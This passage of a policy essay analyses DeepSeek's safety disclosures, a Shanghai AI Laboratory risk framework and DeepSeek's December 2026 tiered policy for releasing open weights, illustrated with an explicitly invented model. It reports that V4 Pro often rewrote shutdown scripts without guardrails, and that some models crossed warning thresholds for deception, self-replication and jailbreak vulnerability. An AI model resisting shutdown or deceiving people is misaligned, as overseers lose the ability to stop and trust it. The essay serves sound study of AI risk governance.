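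The results were mixed. Parameter, a news site, reports that R1 and V3 scored slightly above average in a comparison with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepSeek judged that R1 was "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. Every model in the comparison, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, gave more harmful answers when testers used jailbreaks, and the open models were the most vulnerable.

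*Nature* received the paper in February and accepted it in July, so DeepSeek added this material within about five months. It evidently had the staff to run such tests and was willing to publish an unflattering result to get into a famous journal. But the reviewers had limited leverage, because DeepSeek had chosen to submit the paper and could have withdrawn it.

The supplement also disclosed more about how DeepSeek had trained its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the university's work on its transparency index, quotes DeepSeek's admission that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Stanford still gave DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquired its data.

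DeepSeek published another document in 2025 that fits domestic rules more closely. According to Chow, in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, it described how the company filters training data and warned about hallucination and misuse, at a time when Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. DeepSeek said the document was meant to protect users' "right to know and control". It reads like the public summary of a service's models and algorithms that the Chinese content standard requires. DeepSeek gave the regulator roughly the description it wanted, just as it had given reviewers roughly the safety evaluations they asked for.

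The *South China Morning Post* story that Chang and Hsiao summarise, about DeepSeek's unpublished frontier tests, appeared in the same month as the *Nature* paper. The company therefore seems to have had two sets of results at about the same time, under the same managers and regulator. It published the results on harmful answers, which reviewers had requested, but not those that reportedly covered self-replication and cyberattacks, which nobody with any leverage is known to have requested.

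This is good evidence that demand matters, but the two sets of results also differed in subject. DeepSeek may have held back the self-replication results because they could cause more alarm than results about rude or illegal answers. The journal's influence also did not last, as DeepSeek still received an F for risk assessment in the Summer 2026 Safety Index.

### A framework from a state-backed laboratory

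The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since issued version 2.0. The framework sets red lines, which mark outcomes that developers must not allow, and yellow lines, which give early warning. Evaluators judge where a model falls relative to these lines by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

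The laboratory applied this method in an evaluation report covering seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

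These findings are weak evidence of what a company could safely publish. The laboratory has state support and doesn't depend on selling a chatbot, so a worrying result does it little harm. A warning about another developer's model may even help it get more funding.

Companies did gain a Chinese template for safety frameworks in July 2025. Before then, a Chinese developer would mainly have had to adapt an American company's framework, which was awkward while officials and state media distrusted American warnings. DeepSeek later used the Chinese template, and its policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews is less careful than the other outlets that covered the policy, and wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing. DeepSeek published its policy 17 months after the template's first version, so the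 lack of a template can't have been the only obstacle.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It is a safety framework in METR's sense, and none of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count is known to have published one before.

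The fullest account of the policy is by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open-sourced"). For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators have to answer three questions in order:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Is it inclined to do it?
3. Can the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level?

The second question matters because a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) points out that DeepSeek treats these as different situations. The evaluators then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record how uncertain they are. They also have to consider how much the model adds to existing risk, alone and in combination with other models.

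DeepSeek assesses its hosted service, which people use through the website or the API, separately from a release of the weights. Before it releases a model's weights, it has to test the model without the hosted service's filters, because the download doesn't include them. Testing this way addresses the main weakness of the refusal tests in the Chinese content standard, although testers would also have to retrain the model to find out how easily someone could remove its built-in refusals.

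DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each of the four risk areas. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that rating each area separately prevents a good average from hiding one dangerous ability.

- **L1:** The model is below the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may host it and release its weights after the ordinary safety assessment.
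- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the red lines, and strictly apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release. Before releasing the weights, it must also complete the tests without filters, consider a staged release, and get explicit approval from its ethics committee.
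- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the frontier models. DeepSeek may not release its weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and staff have recorded that margin internally.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can then pause, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

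The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This rule is sensible, but the committee that approves open releases includes managers and product staff, who may be keen to launch.

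### An imagined model in the three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek wants to release the weights of an imaginary model, E-2. Its staff have tested E-2 without filters and compared it with the strongest open-weight model and the strongest closed one. The figures are invented, and a real assessment would use many tests in each area.

| Area and test | E-2 | Strongest open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier |
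|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks: hacking tasks completed, out of 40 | 18 | 12 | 30 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks: expert questions answered correctly | 45% | 52% | 70% | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation: volunteers persuaded of a false claim | 26% | 20% | 25% | L3 |
| Loss of control: self-replication tasks completed, out of 20 | 3 | 5 | 9 | L1 |

E-2 is behind the best closed model in three of the four areas, but DeepSeek still can't release its weights freely. Anyone who downloads the model gets all its abilities, so its ability to manipulate is enough to prevent a free release. In the meantime, DeepSeek could offer E-2 through its own website if the hosted version passes a separate assessment with filters running.

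Engineers then retrain E-2, and it persuades only 21% of the volunteers, which moves it from L3 to L2 for manipulation. DeepSeek now has to complete the red-line analysis for manipulation and cyberattacks, apply safeguards and consider releasing the model in stages. If the committee approves, anyone can download E-2.

E-2's tier depends on other companies' models, so it can change even when E-2 does not. If another developer releases an open-weight model that completes 20 of the hacking tasks, E-2 drops to L1 for cyberattacks. That is reasonable if criminals could already use the stronger model. But if several developers follow this rule, each new release makes the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek also has a duty to consider the combined effect of many models, which could limit the problem if its evaluators take that duty seriously for models in L1.

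The tiers in DeepSeek's policy would have restricted the company little so far. Based on Concordia AI's comparison with the strongest open-weight models, V4 Pro would fall in L1 in every area, even though it often rewrote shutdown scripts when it ran without guardrails. The policy requires DeepSeek to assess this tendency, but the tiers are based on comparisons of capabilities. They will start to restrict DeepSeek more if it catches up with its rivals.

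### Does the policy promise public results?

DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally. Yicai Global describes "traceable internal written records", and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis. DeepSeek might therefore release its most dangerous model without outsiders learning how large the margin was or how the company had measured it. The company relies on expert judgement to assess the margin and has set no fixed numerical limits.

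But according to 程, DeepSeek does promise in the policy to publish a model card with every general-purpose model it releases. The card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered and summarise the results, including those from outside testers. It must also give the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing the model.

This promise is much firmer than the ones Chinese companies made in the industry alliance's 2024 commitments, because it applies to each model and includes results. Its value will depend on how DeepSeek interprets "summary". The invented entry on E-1's hacking tasks would meet the requirement. The sentence "E-2 was below the red lines in all four areas" might also meet it, although SemiAnalysis would not count it as a result.

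If DeepSeek decides not to release a model, it may never publish a card for it. The most alarming results could then stay private because the policy had worked, and the public would mostly read about models that passed. DeepSeek could solve this problem by publishing a short notice whenever a red line stops a release, but the reported contents of the policy don't include that requirement.

刘 doubts that companies will always enforce voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. 程 wonders whether DeepSeek can keep up the tests without guardrails and how it will quantify a safety margin. The first model card under the policy will give an early indication, because anyone can check whether it contains results for all four areas on launch day.

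### What led DeepSeek to publish the policy?

DeepSeek's stated reason in the policy is that the abilities of AI models have increased sharply and a growing body of research suggests that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). This explains why a company might act in 2026 rather than 2024, but not why DeepSeek acted before its competitors. V4 Pro was weaker than the best open-weight models, so their developers had more reason to worry.

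Rising capability fits the wider pattern. Within about three months, Zhipu published its note on GLM-5.3, ByteDance created its safety team and DeepSeek commissioned or completed its outside assessment. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent also worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, in November to test its Hy4 model before release. An industry-wide cause is more likely to explain this cluster than one specific to DeepSeek.

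European law is another possible common cause. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It is unclear whether any went to DeepSeek.

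The wording of DeepSeek's policy suggests European influence. In 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that European law did not apply to it, yet its policy now uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and covers nearly the same four dangers as the European code of practice. The code also calls for risk tiers and a safety margin. METR (2025) had published a sample framework for companies that follow the code, which it also offers in Chinese. Some security duties in that framework depend on a comparison with open-weight models. DeepSeek could have taken these ideas from METR's framework, but it could also have found most of them in the work of Concordia AI, which the EU's AI Office had invited to a workshop on outside evaluators.

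But DeepSeek did not follow the European code closely. It left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the code requires developers to consider. The code also distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department. DeepSeek's committee both oversees the policy and carries it out. A company writing mainly to satisfy European officials would probably have avoided these departures from the code, and could have sent most of the material to the AI Office privately.

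Chinese ethics rules are the best explanation for DeepSeek's committee. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules that require companies to set up AI ethics committees. The draft had called for them only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. China's general rules on science ethics, from 2023, already called for committees of at least seven people, the same minimum that DeepSeek adopted. DeepSeek then gave its committee the job of approving open releases. The ethics rules don't explain the three tiers or the promise to publish results.

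The argument that investors prompted DeepSeek to publish the policy rests mainly on timing. Two weeks before the policy came out, the news outlet Yicai reported 31 backers in the company's large funding round. New shareholders might want evidence that the company manages its risks. But the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control, and the press reports on the policy mention no demand from investors. Pressure from DeepSeek's investors also wouldn't explain what Zhipu, ByteDance and Tencent did that autumn.

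Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro came out only a week before the policy, too soon for DeepSeek to have read the results, formed a committee and designed three tiers in response. The two documents were more likely part of the same plan. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails, as the policy now requires, and covered all of the policy's risk areas. DeepSeek had therefore tried out much of its new procedure on V4 Pro before publishing it.
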